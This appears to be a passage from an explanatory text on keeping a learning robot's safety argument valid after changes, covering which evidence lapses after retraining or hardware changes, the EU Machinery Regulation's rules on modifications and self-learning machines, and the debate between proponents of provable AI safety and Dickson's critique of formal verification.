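A safety argument describes one version of the robot in one place. After a change, the makers have to work out which pieces of evidence no longer apply:

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network, with the scanner and brakes unchanged | Proofs about the network, rules extracted from it, driving tests | The scanner's certificate and the measured stopping distances |
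| Lowering a distance in a rule | Proofs and tests that used the old distance | Detection tests and brake measurements |
| Replacing the camera or its network | Detection rates, calibration and probability thresholds | Brake measurements and distances based on them, unless the delay has changed |
| Fitting new tyres or carrying heavier loads | Brake measurements and every distance or proof based on them | Most detection tests |
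| Moving to another building | The hazard list, detection tests and floor measurements | Failure rates of the electronic parts |

The first row shows the practical advantage of a separate safety function. The makers can retrain the network every month without certifying the scanner again. They still need to repeat the driving tests, because with a new network the robot may rely on the scanner more often when it approaches people.

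A tree extracted from a network no longer describes it after retraining. Comparing the old tree with a new one may show that a threshold has moved from 1.5 m to 1.2 m, but tree-fitting programs can also return quite different tests for nearly identical behaviour. Running both networks on the same grid of situations and inspecting every situation where their commands differ is safer. A rule edit that looks harmless needs the same comparison, because lowering one threshold may make another branch of the tree reachable.

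The Machinery Regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" is too narrow for an engineer to use in deciding what to check again. It covers only changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, that create a hazard or increase a risk, and that require new protective measures of certain kinds. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A planned monthly update to the network would not count, even though none of the proofs about the old network would apply to the new one.

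The regulation is stricter about changes that the machine makes to itself. The risk assessment must set the limits of each safety function, and neither operators nor the machine may change settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous, even while the machine is learning. The simplest way to comply is to let the robot collect data but keep its safety function fixed. The machine must also log which versions of its safety software have been installed and keep that log for five years. After an accident, the log can show whether the robot was running the version described in the safety argument.

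### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes going much further than certifying an emergency brake. It argues that a powerful AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. For a robot, the guarantee might be that the probability of harm stays below some small number.

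Proponents of safety proofs argue that testing is limited because a capable system may behave differently in situations nobody tested. They add that other people can check a proof without trusting the developer, and that AI could do much of the work of writing the world models and proofs.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Proving that a robot won't injure people would require an accurate model of bodies, materials and behaviour, and precise measurements of the initial conditions. Dickson doubts that anyone will soon have such models for the threats people worry about most. He adds that supplying a proof with a machine isn't enough, because whoever relies on it has to inspect the hardware repeatedly to confirm that it still matches the proof.

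Defenders of the approach can reply that the model only has to bound what will happen, not predict it exactly. A stopping proof for the corridor robot assumes only that people stay below 1.6 m/s and that the brakes deliver at least 0.87 m/s². Dalrymple and colleagues state their guarantees relative to a model, which may include uncertainty. Engineers already certify aircraft and bridges using simplified models with safety margins.

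Wide margins don't help with something the model leaves out. Ivanov and colleagues' race car hit walls even with networks that had been proved safe, because their model didn't account for missing laser rays. They could add them to the model afterwards only because the crashes had exposed the problem. Learning of an omission this way is tolerable for a small car in a hallway, but it would not be for a machine whose first failure could kill someone.

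Part of the disagreement can be put into a formula:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm while the model holds) + P(the model fails)

If a proof limits the first term to one in a billion per hour, but the floor is more slippery than the model allows once in 10,000 hours, the guarantee for the physical robot is about one in 10,000 per hour. Lowering the second term requires measurements, which are also subject to the 3/n limit. A monitor and a tested fallback can help, because a model failure that leads to a safe stop harms nobody.

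Dickson's objection is therefore stronger for broader guarantees. A guarantee that a robot won't drive into anyone in a particular corridor depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure and monitor. But guaranteeing that it won't harm anyone in a house would require a model that covers medicines, stairs, hot drinks and allergies, and nobody knows how to write one.
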